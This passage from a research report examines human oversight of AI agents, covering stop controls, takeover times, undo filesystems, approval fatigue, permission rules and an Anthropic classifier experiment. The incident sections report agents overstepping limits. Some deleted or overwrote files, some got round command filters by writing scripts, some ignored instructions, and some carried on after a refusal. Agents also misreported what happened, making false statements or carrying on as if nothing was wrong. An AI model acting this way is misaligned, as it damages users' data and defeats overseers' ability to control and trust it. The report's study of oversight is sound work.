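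The system also needs a state in which it can safely stop. An agent drafting a report can usually stop at any point, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway can't. An agent stopped while moving a customer database may leave some records in two places and others in neither. Designers can divide such work into steps that either finish or change nothing, and let a stop take effect between them. But then the supervisor has to wait for the current step to end, which is wrong if that step is the harmful one. A sensible interface would therefore offer both a pause at the next safe point and an immediate stop.

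### Knowing which mode the system is in

A mode is a setting that changes what a system does with the same input. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, Sarter and Woods (1995) studied mode errors in airliner cockpits, where automated flight systems had many modes and could make some mode changes without a command from the pilot. In older devices, the usual mode error was to do something that would have been right in another mode. Automation that changes its own mode adds errors of omission, in which the pilot fails to act because they don't know the mode has changed.

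The crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992, which killed 87 of the 96 people on board, may have resulted from a mode error. The pilots set the descent with a knob that had two modes. In one, "−3.3" meant an angle of 3.3 degrees, or roughly 800 feet a minute at approach speed. In the other, "−33" meant 3,300 feet a minute, and the aircraft came down at about that rate. The investigators could not establish what had happened, but they thought it quite likely that the crew had confused the modes.

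Experienced operators also have this kind of confusion. In an earlier simulator study, *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II* (1994), Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a scenario with many tasks that required the automation. The pilots' difficulties came mainly from gaps in their awareness of the automation's modes and their understanding of how it worked. These difficulties mattered most in unusual situations with little time.

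Herrmann describes a mode error among truck drivers. Automatic emergency brakes sometimes react needlessly when a car joins the motorway just ahead, so some drivers switch them off there and then forget to switch them on again. He proposes a button that interrupts the brake assistant for a set time, after which it returns and signals that it has done so. The driver no longer has to remember to switch it on, but the mode now changes without a command from the driver at that moment, which is what surprised the pilots. The design depends on the driver noticing the signal, so Herrmann requires the interface to always show everyone affected by the change who is in control.

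Yue's case can also be seen as a mode error. She believed her agent was in a suggestion-only mode. That mode existed only as a sentence in the model's context, so no indicator changed when compaction removed the sentence. If the software had enforced the restriction, compaction could not have removed it, and the app could have displayed it.

### The time condition

A control can prevent harm only if

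detection + understanding + decision + action + system response < time until the harm is irreversible

where both sides start from the moment the system begins the harmful action, or from its request if it asks a person to take over. The table works this out for an agent that permanently deletes five files a second and for a car that asks its driver to take over. The numbers are invented, except that the driver's 6 seconds come from an experiment described below.

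| | Agent deleting files | Car handing over to its driver |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60 s | 1 s |
| Understanding | 30 s | 3 s |
| Decision | 10 s | 1 s |
| Action | 20 s | 1 s |
| System response | 5 s | 2.6 s |
| Total | 125 s | 8.6 s |
| Time until irreversible | 0.2 s for the first file | 10 s |

Suppose an agent deletes five files a second, and its supervisor's stop command takes effect 125 seconds after it starts, when it has deleted 625 files. If the folder held 10,000 files, the supervisor has saved about 94% of them, but if it held 500, the agent finished 25 seconds before the stop took effect. A faster stop button helps only a little, because stopping the agent 10 seconds sooner would save at most 50 files. If deleted files instead went to a trash folder that keeps them for 30 days, the supervisor could restore all of them during that time.

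Delaying irreversible harm is often better than trying to make people respond faster, because designers can extend the time available by far more than people can speed up. A veto window also gives people more time. Yue may also have had more time than it seemed, because one of the agent's commands was labelled as moving emails to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days.

The car has much less room for delay. It is travelling at 113 km/h, or about 31 metres a second, and warns the driver 10 seconds, or 313 metres, before a closed lane. A driver who takes 6 seconds to respond covers 188 of those metres. Braking hard to a standstill takes another 82 metres, leaving about 43.

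The 6 seconds come from *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), which measured how long 26 drivers took to resume control in a motorway simulator when nothing was urgent. The median was about 4.5 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and about 6 for those who had been reading. Individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, and this range matters more for safety than the median. At the speed in the example, the slowest driver would have travelled about 800 metres before taking over.

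Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, combined 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over. Averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already experienced a takeover. They were slower when they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. Many of the studies involved emergencies, which probably explains much of why their average was shorter than the times Eriksson and Stanton found.

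Takeover time also usually ends with the driver's first movement of the wheel or pedals, which can come before the driver understands the situation. In a conference paper, Schwarz cites data suggesting that drivers need around 15 seconds to regain control from a highly automated car and up to 40 seconds to stabilise it completely. The research that Saghafian and colleagues cite, in which distracted drivers often needed about 27 seconds to recover, also suggests that allowing 3 seconds for understanding is optimistic.

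Under UN Regulation No. 157, a car that keeps to its lane automatically must normally give the driver at least 10 seconds to take over after asking them to. If the driver doesn't respond, the car has to bring itself to a stop, because even a warning that gave enough time to 95 drivers in 100 would be too short for the other five.

### Taking over after a long time watching

People respond worse to a system's failures when they have been watching it than when they have been doing the work themselves. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied this with a car navigation task. People made decisions with an expert system set to one of five levels of automation, from none to full. The expert system then failed, and they had to decide alone. People who had worked with automation took longer to decide than those who had worked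 without it, and full automation had the worst effect. People who had used full automation could still perceive the facts of the situation but understood their meaning less well. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had switched from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

How well a person can take over also depends on which part of the work the machine does. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment in which 30 people controlled a simulated process at different levels of automation. People performed best when the computer carried out the actions, but only while it worked. When it failed, those who had not been carrying out actions themselves recovered less well.

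In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues looked for the same pattern across 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. These declines were most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. AI agents are well past that point because they are built to choose actions.

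The pattern may be weaker among professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, did not find it when licensed operators ran a simulated nuclear plant. Most earlier experiments used simple tasks and participants with little training, so they may exaggerate the loss for people who know the process well. They may also understate it for people who have watched a reliable system for months instead of an hour.

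According to *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), as an automated system becomes more reliable, the people overseeing it become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over when needed. The paper calls this the automation conundrum.

This evidence is about taking over and applies much less to stopping. Somebody who presses "stop" needs to know only that something is wrong, while somebody who takes over has to know what the system was doing, how far it got and what comes next. The user who stops the invoice agent can spend an hour working out which invoices it has posted, but a driver who takes over at 113 km/h has seconds to work out what the car was doing and what to do next. If a system can stop safely, it should do so before it hands over, and show the person a summary of the current state. A remote operator who is asked to help a driverless car needs the same summary.

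### Undo as a form of control

Undo lets a supervisor correct an action after it has happened, which removes most of the time pressure. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied how often undo is missing, using 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 about agents misusing files on their users' computers. Of these, 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack, and the rest described weaknesses. Among the 207, 44% involved overwriting or otherwise changing files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets such as passwords. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project folder the agent was working in.

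Where the outcome was known, users could recover easily in 31% of cases. In another 29%, recovery took substantial effort, such as restoring backups, and in 40% some or all of the loss was permanent. In one case, an agent trying to delete a file named "~" deleted the user's whole home directory, because many systems use that character to stand for it.

What the agent said would often not have alerted the user to the harm. In 68% of the reports where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it made false statements about what had happened. Users noticed the harm at once in 83% of the reports where this was known. That figure is probably too high for agents in general, because people rarely report damage they haven't noticed. The other percentages also come only from incidents that people chose to publish, and they don't measure how often agents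 damage files.

The reports contain other cases like Yue's. In 38, the model ignored an instruction that it had, and in 28 the instruction was no longer in its context. Software restrictions failed in 147 reports. The most common reason, in 77, was that the rules covered only the agent's built-in file tools, so the agent could do the same thing with an operating system command. In 52, a filter checked the text of such commands instead of their effect. A filter that blocks the standard delete command, for example, doesn't stop an agent from writing a short Python program that deletes the same file.

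Zhong and colleagues conclude that the filesystem, the part of the operating system that stores and retrieves files, is a better place for control, since every change to a file has to pass through it. They built a filesystem called YoloFS. When an agent edits or deletes a file, YoloFS leaves the original in place. It stores any new version separately, logs the change, and keeps a table of what the folder should look like to the agent, so the agent sees its changes as if they were real. At the end, the user sees a list of the files that the agent has added, changed, renamed or deleted, and decides whether to commit the changes or discard them, because the agent cannot commit its own work.

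YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what the command changed. If the result looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can restore them and the user can inspect them later.

Ordinary version control, which programmers use to record successive versions of their code, covers less. It tracks only selected files within a project, and it keeps its history in a folder that the agent can delete.

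Zhong and colleagues tested the design on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. They ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with and without YoloFS. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user before running the command in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8 tasks. In one of these, it saw that a program meant to check code for errors had "deleted two files", judged this unusual and reversed the deletion.

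In the remaining 3 tasks, the agent accepted the damage because it seemed to fit the task. One installation script had replaced the project's settings with default values, which the agent considered "safe and expected". The original files were still intact, so a user could have rejected the changes. However, no people took part in the test. A user who skims the list and commits everything would lose the files, just as they would without YoloFS. The projects were tiny, at 10 to 41 lines of code. In a real project, the deleted documentation might be one line in a list of several hundred changes.

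On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded about as often with YoloFS (99%) as without it (98%), and needed fewer responses from the user (0.4 per task instead of 0.9). It needed fewer because YoloFS lets the agent change project files freely, since the user can still reverse the changes.

Discarding a whole session also throws away the good work in it, and the longer a user waits before reviewing, the more good work there is to lose. Small sessions limit this loss because they contain less work, which is also why small tasks are easier to check.

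Undo cannot reverse effects outside the system. It cannot take back a password that an attacker has learned, and once the invoice agent has sent report.csv to the auditor, deleting the user's copy does not delete the auditor's. YoloFS therefore treats reading differently from writing. When a command tries to read a file for which the user has set no rule, such as a key that gives access to other computers, YoloFS holds the command and asks the user. If the user does not answer in time, YoloFS refuses the read.

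## Do people asked to approve an action actually judge it?

A request like the one from YoloFS protects users only as well as they answer it, but agents ask so often that many people stop reading the requests. Developers call this "approval fatigue."

### How saying yes becomes a reflex

Nearly everything an agent asks to do is harmless. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude classify almost a million actions by its customers' agents. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and the users presumably wanted most of those.

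Suppose a user gets 50 permission prompts a day, and one in 1,000 asks to approve a harmful action. Reading each prompt for 15 seconds takes about 12 minutes a day, or roughly four hours for every harmful action. That is worthwhile if the action would leak a customer database, but not if it would delete a scratch file.

The user learns from experience to skip the reading, because each time they do, they save 15 seconds and see no harm. Refusing takes even more time than reading, because the agent stops or tries another route and the user has to work out what it should do instead. Harm from a mistaken approval is rare and appears late. In the invoice case, the user might learn about the raw rows only when the auditor mentions them weeks later, and by then they may have forgotten the prompt.

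After a few hundred prompts, the user may recognise the box and click without taking in the words. This is worse than deliberately choosing which prompts to skip, because the user may no longer notice an odd one and stop to read it.

### Habituation to warnings and consent dialogs

People respond less to a stimulus as it is repeated, which psychologists call habituation. Security researchers have studied it for years. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, reports brain scans in which visual processing dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and dropped further after that.

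In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) paid online workers to dismiss the same dialog as many times as they could in five minutes. At first, only the "yes" button worked, and one line of text counted the dialogs dismissed so far. Partway through, the researchers enabled the "no" button and replaced the count with an instruction to press it and finish early. Only 14% of people did so the first time the instruction appeared, and about 60% never did. The first-time figure was 13% in a group that had seen just 22 dialogs before the change. The set-up was extreme because, before the change, the line had been useless and people could not answer "no", but it shows how quickly people can stop noticing a line of text, even when reading it would let them finish early.

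In a field experiment closer to everyday use, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (*Tuning Out Security Warnings*, 2018) had 102 students choose and install apps on their own phones for three weeks. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions that the app wanted. The researchers told the students to reject any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and checked that they knew the list. The students rejected 87% of these apps at the start but only 64% by the end. The rate fell to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same, and to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance. A day without warnings restored some of the lost attention.

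These students knew which permissions to refuse. They saw only about five warnings a day, and more than a third of them listed a forbidden permission. An agent's user may see ten times as many prompts, with far fewer harmful ones and no list of what to refuse.

Habituation can also spread from one message to another. In *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019), people who had got used to a routine notice paid less attention to a security warning they had never seen before, and were less likely to heed it. The effect depended on how much the two looked alike, and the researchers ruled out tiredness as the cause. Since an agent's permission prompts usually share one layout, approving fifty harmless file edits may well weaken a person's attention to the first request to send a file outside the company.

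People respond to consent dialogs in a similar way. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell tested variations of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People accepted more readily when the dialog looked more like a software licence agreement, which suggests that they were responding to a familiar kind of box. Polite wording and buttons that stressed that the choice was voluntary made people less likely to consent.

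Yet people do heed some warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed 25.4 million warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers during normal use. Users continued past only 7% to 23% of the warnings about malicious software and fake websites, but past 70% of Chrome's warnings that it could not establish a secure connection. Among these connection warnings, users ignored the most common type of error most often (82%) and fastest.

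The warnings about malicious and fake sites were almost always right, while the connection warnings often came from honest but badly configured websites. The warnings also differed in design, so accuracy may not explain the whole gap. Still, a permission prompt is more like the connection warnings, because it appears often and usually concerns something harmless.

### A dangerous command in 1,053 sessions

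Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the largest test of approval with an AI agent. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user approves commands one at a time. In auto mode, a classifier (another AI model) checks actions before they run and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

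Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers believed was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also ran the classifier on the same commands.

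The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

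The testers would have added very little as a second check to the classifier. They stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that it missed, which would have raised the combined catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. The testers' decline fits the research on habituation, but the people who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

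Fatigue during the session can't explain most of the misses, however, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from other software. Some may not have understood the command, and others may not have cared what happened to a test environment. The experiment does not separate these causes.

### How much of the result carries over to real work

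The testers had no code of their own at risk. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people did a banking task while seeing increasingly alarming signs of danger. Two thirds of those playing a role ignored every sign, compared with one third of those using their own passwords. Akhawe and Felt discuss another laboratory study in which more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through a warning. Having something at stake roughly doubled the share of people who heeded the signs in the banking task. If it also doubled the testers' catch rate, that rate would still be only about 27%. This is a guess based on a different task, and a developer who knows a project well might do much better.

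Anthropic also had a reason to want this result, because it published the study to justify making auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. The commands it chose were clearly dangerous, and a classifier built to block destructive actions should catch those fairly easily. Real mistakes can be harder to recognise. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic engineering post, reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

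The August comparison also includes no false alarm rate for the testers or the classifier. In the earlier test, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic staff, so its lead probably didn't come from blocking actions indiscriminately.

The study therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that people who approve commands one after another on a project that isn't theirs miss most of the dangerous ones and probably get worse as the prompts accumulate. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for the testers' lack of involvement to explain easily. The study does not show how many dangerous commands a careful developer would catch in their own code. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for somebody who reviews every action carefully, and it recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Other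 experiments have found quite different catch rates, partly because they measured different tasks.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic supports the experiment with data from ordinary use. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which the company takes as a sign that many click through by reflex. But careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. The table shows two invented reviewers who each answer 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful.

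| Reviewer | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 9 of 10 | 21 of 990 | 97% |
| Careless | 1 of 10 | 29 of 990 | 97% |

Both have the same approval rate, but one catches nine times as many harmful requests. The 97% approval rate is therefore compatible with reflexive clicking but is hardly evidence for it.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, so they don't approve everything. A plan is probably easier to judge than a shell command because it concerns what the user wants. But a plan is also more likely to need changes, and rejecting it is a normal way to improve it, so someone who read both with equal care might still reject many more plans than commands.

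Users' efforts to avoid prompts are stronger evidence of impatience. By June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered Python or Node, which can run almost any program, so they effectively allowed nearly everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts. These choices may be sensible when the agent runs in an isolated environment, but they often mean that the user is not asked to approve anything.

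Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

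This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. If people follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves, more of the work that can do serious harm will happen under manual approval. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose one session in 10,000 does serious harm in either mode, and the systems always flag it. If they flag 16 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 42 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions, the harmful session makes up 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions, although both modes are equally safe. The real flagging rates may be very different, but without them the figures can't show which mode causes less harm.

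### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they rely less on approving each action. According to Anthropic's data from February 2026, users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

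Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. A new user who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something looks wrong. In this report's terms, they move from approval to observation and control. Anthropic also mentions two other possible explanations. Manual approval was the default at the time, so some users may have taken a while to change a setting they never liked. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

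People may interrupt an agent more often without catching more harmful actions. They most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons, though some corrections may have stopped one.

Watching also gets harder as agents work for longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is easy for a person to follow, but the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes. In a separate analysis of customers' agents, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on the most complex. Some users who stop approving actions may therefore not watch much either, like the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues, who left agents to work unwatched.

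### Why practitioners say yes

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| How they handle permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
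| Check the file that the request names | 31.8% |
| Look at the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

These figures probably flatter the respondents, who volunteered for the survey and described their own behaviour.

The interviews help explain why attention declines. One practitioner who checked each request found it "exhausting". Another worried about permissions at first, but said "I stopped caring" because the requests were so similar. A third said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Deadlines reduced attention further. One developer with three hours to deliver would read nothing, test the result and ship it. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or time pressure, so a system shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference.

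Refusing can also seem futile. One practitioner refused several requests from Codex, which eventually stopped asking but kept working. The practitioner could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal. Someone who expects an agent to get the same result another way has less reason to study its next request.

However, most practitioners do not treat all requests alike. Of the respondents, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Almost all were more willing to let an agent read than take other actions (98.1%), and most were more willing to approve requests in an isolated environment (82.2%). Over half said they would never grant access to sensitive data or full administrative control.

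Focusing on requests that look risky is a reasonable way to use limited attention, and it would probably catch an obvious danger such as a command to delete a whole disk. It works less well when the danger isn't clear from the type of request. The invoice agent first went wrong after reading a vendor's note, and nearly everyone grants that kind of access. Its later request to send report.csv looked routine, so a practitioner looking for unusual requests would have had little reason to examine it.

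## Which actions should need approval, and what should the request show?

People have limited attention for approval requests, so a designer has to choose which actions to ask about and what each request should show. Asking just before each action is one of several arrangements.

| Form | When the person decides | In the invoice case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action by action | Just before each action | The agent asks before it sends report.csv | Requests pile up |
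| Plan | Before the work starts | The user approves "match six invoices, send totals to the auditor" | The agent can depart from the plan |
| Standing rule | In advance, for a whole kind of action | "Ask before sending anything outside the company" | One rule has to fit cases that nobody has foreseen |
| Veto window | In a limited time after an announcement | The file goes out in ten minutes unless the user stops it | Silence counts as a yes |
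| Automated review | Only when a program refers an action to the person | The program lets the matching run and refers the email | Nobody sees the harmful actions that the program lets through |

Designers can combine these approaches. Plans seem worth submitting for approval, since Claude Code users reject 39% of them but only 3% of permission prompts. But the invoice agent departed from its plan after starting work. Approving a plan protects the user from such changes only if software compares later actions with the plan and requests approval again when they differ.

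### What current agents offer

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions, and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They examined three steps: how the user states a permission, how the system turns it into an internal policy, and how it enforces that policy. Each step can fail. If a user writes "only totals may go to the auditor", an AI model may translate this into the wrong rule. If another model then judges each action against the rule, its judgments can vary, and planted text may mislead it. Ordinary program code applies the rule the same way every time, but somebody has to define the rule exactly.

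Every proposal had at least one of three aims: little work for the user, precisely defined policies, and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI model's judgment. None fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

The commercial agents did better at letting users change permissions, but users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they could barely see or adjust. In chat mode, ChatGPT asked about every action that a permission covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve such actions in advance. In agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they found no permission settings, and ChatGPT opened Gmail without asking.

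The labels could also mislead. Anthropic's Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even under a setting called "Needs approval". In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, users could not withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it in a session, and the access remained if they reopened the session later, so a user who thought they were answering one question had in effect made a lasting rule. These products change quickly, and Anthropic and OpenAI may have altered the details since.

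### Standing rules that turned back into requests

A standing rule could spare the user both the prompts and the opaque reviewer, because the user decides once and the software applies that decision every time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 of these. The other seven were overreach, or actions beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages.

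One group approved or refused every action. Another had an automated reviewer, which allowed eight actions and referred ten to the person, including all seven cases of overreach. A third group set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

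| | Action by action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach approved when the person was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than action-by-action approval (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

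The rules protected so little mainly because most of them left the decision until the system asked for approval. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Most overreach therefore triggered a request, and people approved 133 of those 199 requests. Only 15 cases of overreach ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Private information is the clearest example. Both actions of this kind were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking anything the day's tasks required. Yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask", and 17 of those 23 then let the assistant read their private messages. Their choice was understandable, since they didn't know what the tasks would require, and across all four categories "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required. But people didn't always stick to their earlier views either. In 24 of the 56 cases where someone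 received a request for an action they had said the assistant should never take, they approved it.

It is unclear why people with standing rules approved more of the overreach they saw. Those who chose "never" received no requests for that kind of action, so the people left to answer were probably more permissive. But this can't explain the lower overall blocking rate, because that rate counts everything the "never" rules stopped. People who had set rules may have felt that the screening was already done, but the experiment didn't test this.

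An action can also overreach without causing harm. Every participant with standing rules who was asked to approve a call to the airport to confirm the flight did so, as did 88% of those who approved action by action. Many may have found the call helpful. Without it, the approval rates would be 61% with standing rules and 32% with action-by-action approval, so the gap remains. The experiment was short and put no real money or data at risk. Over months of use, rules might save far more time than they did in one simulated day.

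Yan suggests that an interface should show people which actions would trigger approval requests before they choose "ask". It could also propose a narrower rule after repeated approvals, such as always allowing messages to one particular colleague. But Salerno and colleagues concluded that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue. If so, a rule based on them would make the lapse permanent. The user should at least confirm the rule separately, when no action is waiting.

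A rule also works only if software recognises the actions it covers. Yan built a program that uses an AI model to sort tools by their consequences, based on their descriptions. With simulated "never" rules, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. The experiment avoided such errors by sorting the 18 actions in advance, so the same rules might protect people less in real use.

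### Acting only with consent, or acting unless vetoed

Automation researchers distinguish management by consent, in which a machine waits for approval before acting, from management by exception, in which it acts unless somebody objects. In *Automation management strategies pilot preferences and operational experiences*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred management by consent, mostly because it left them in control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, the workload was high or the task was not critical.

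Requiring pilots to consent to the automation's actions didn't ensure that they noticed problems. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict, in which either the instruction had incompatible goals or the automation carried it out inappropriately. Pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so failed to stop the proposed action. They were especially likely to miss conflicts caused by the automation, and missed the most when it did more than they expected.

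*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) gives an example of such an extra effect. When a pilot selects a different landing runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude restrictions already entered for the approach. Pilots often don't notice, because they check for the changes they expect. Distrusting the automation doesn't solve this. In a related dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), low trust in automated systems was associated with worse detection of conflicts, as was high trust in air traffic control.

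The invoice user is in a similar position. They expect the agent to send the auditor a report, and the request shows that it is about to do so. They have no reason to look for raw rows they never asked it to include. A good request therefore has to highlight effects that go beyond the instruction.

Experiments with uncrewed aircraft compare consent and veto more directly, but their results are mixed. Ruff and colleagues found in 2002 that people supervising up to four simulated aircraft performed best and understood the situation best when the automation needed their consent. Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that a follow-up study found no difference.

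Cummings and Mitchell ran an experiment with 12 people, three at each of four levels of automation. At the highest level, the software armed and fired weapons by itself after giving the person up to 30 seconds to veto. Participants at this level best understood what was currently happening, yet they destroyed more wrong targets than those at the two middle levels. Cummings and Mitchell suspect that these participants did not check the software's targets against the latest orders before letting it act. Participants destroyed only eight wrong targets in the whole experiment, so the difference could easily be chance.

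Under heavy workload, people performed worst overall at a level of automation that Cummings and Mitchell liken to consent. This is weak evidence against consent, because the software at that level only recommended changes to the schedule and did not carry them out on approval. People also overused a button for postponing targets, which added to their work.

In *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022), 41 people each worked under both consent and veto with four simulated drones that labelled targets as friendly, neutral or enemy. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 89.1% with consent and 88.5% with veto, and so was the workload. However, people left more of the drones' wrong labels uncorrected under veto, which barely affected accuracy because only two of the 24 labels in each mission were wrong. The study's "veto" was also closer to later review, since the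 drones recorded their labels at once and the person could change them afterwards.

The time allowed for a veto can be far too short. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) describes how American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three people. The operators had about 15 seconds to detect the error, understand it and veto the system's decision. Their displays were confusing and often wrong, and they lacked training for such a complex system.

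Consent can fail in much the same way. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people accepted or rejected plans proposed by simulated combat aircraft. The proposals were usually right, so people fell into the habit of accepting them. At the higher levels of automation, the aircraft attacked more objects that were not targets.

Consent had a small advantage at most in these experiments. A better reason to require it for irreversible actions, such as sending report.csv, is that nothing happens if nobody answers. For an action that the user can undo, such as moving files to another folder, a missed veto does little harm. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, with a way to cancel beforehand or undo afterwards.

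### When a request is worth making

Even where consent is the right arrangement, a request has to justify the time it takes. Compared with simply letting an action run, asking is worthwhile on average if

p·h·L > (1 − p)·f·C + T

- p is the share of these actions that are harmful.
- h is the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that the person refuses.
- L is the loss that a refusal avoids.
- f is the share of harmless actions that the person wrongly refuses.
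- C is the cost of a wrong refusal.
- T is the cost of reviewing one request.

The left side is the harm an average request prevents, and the right side is the loss from needless refusals plus the value of the person's time.

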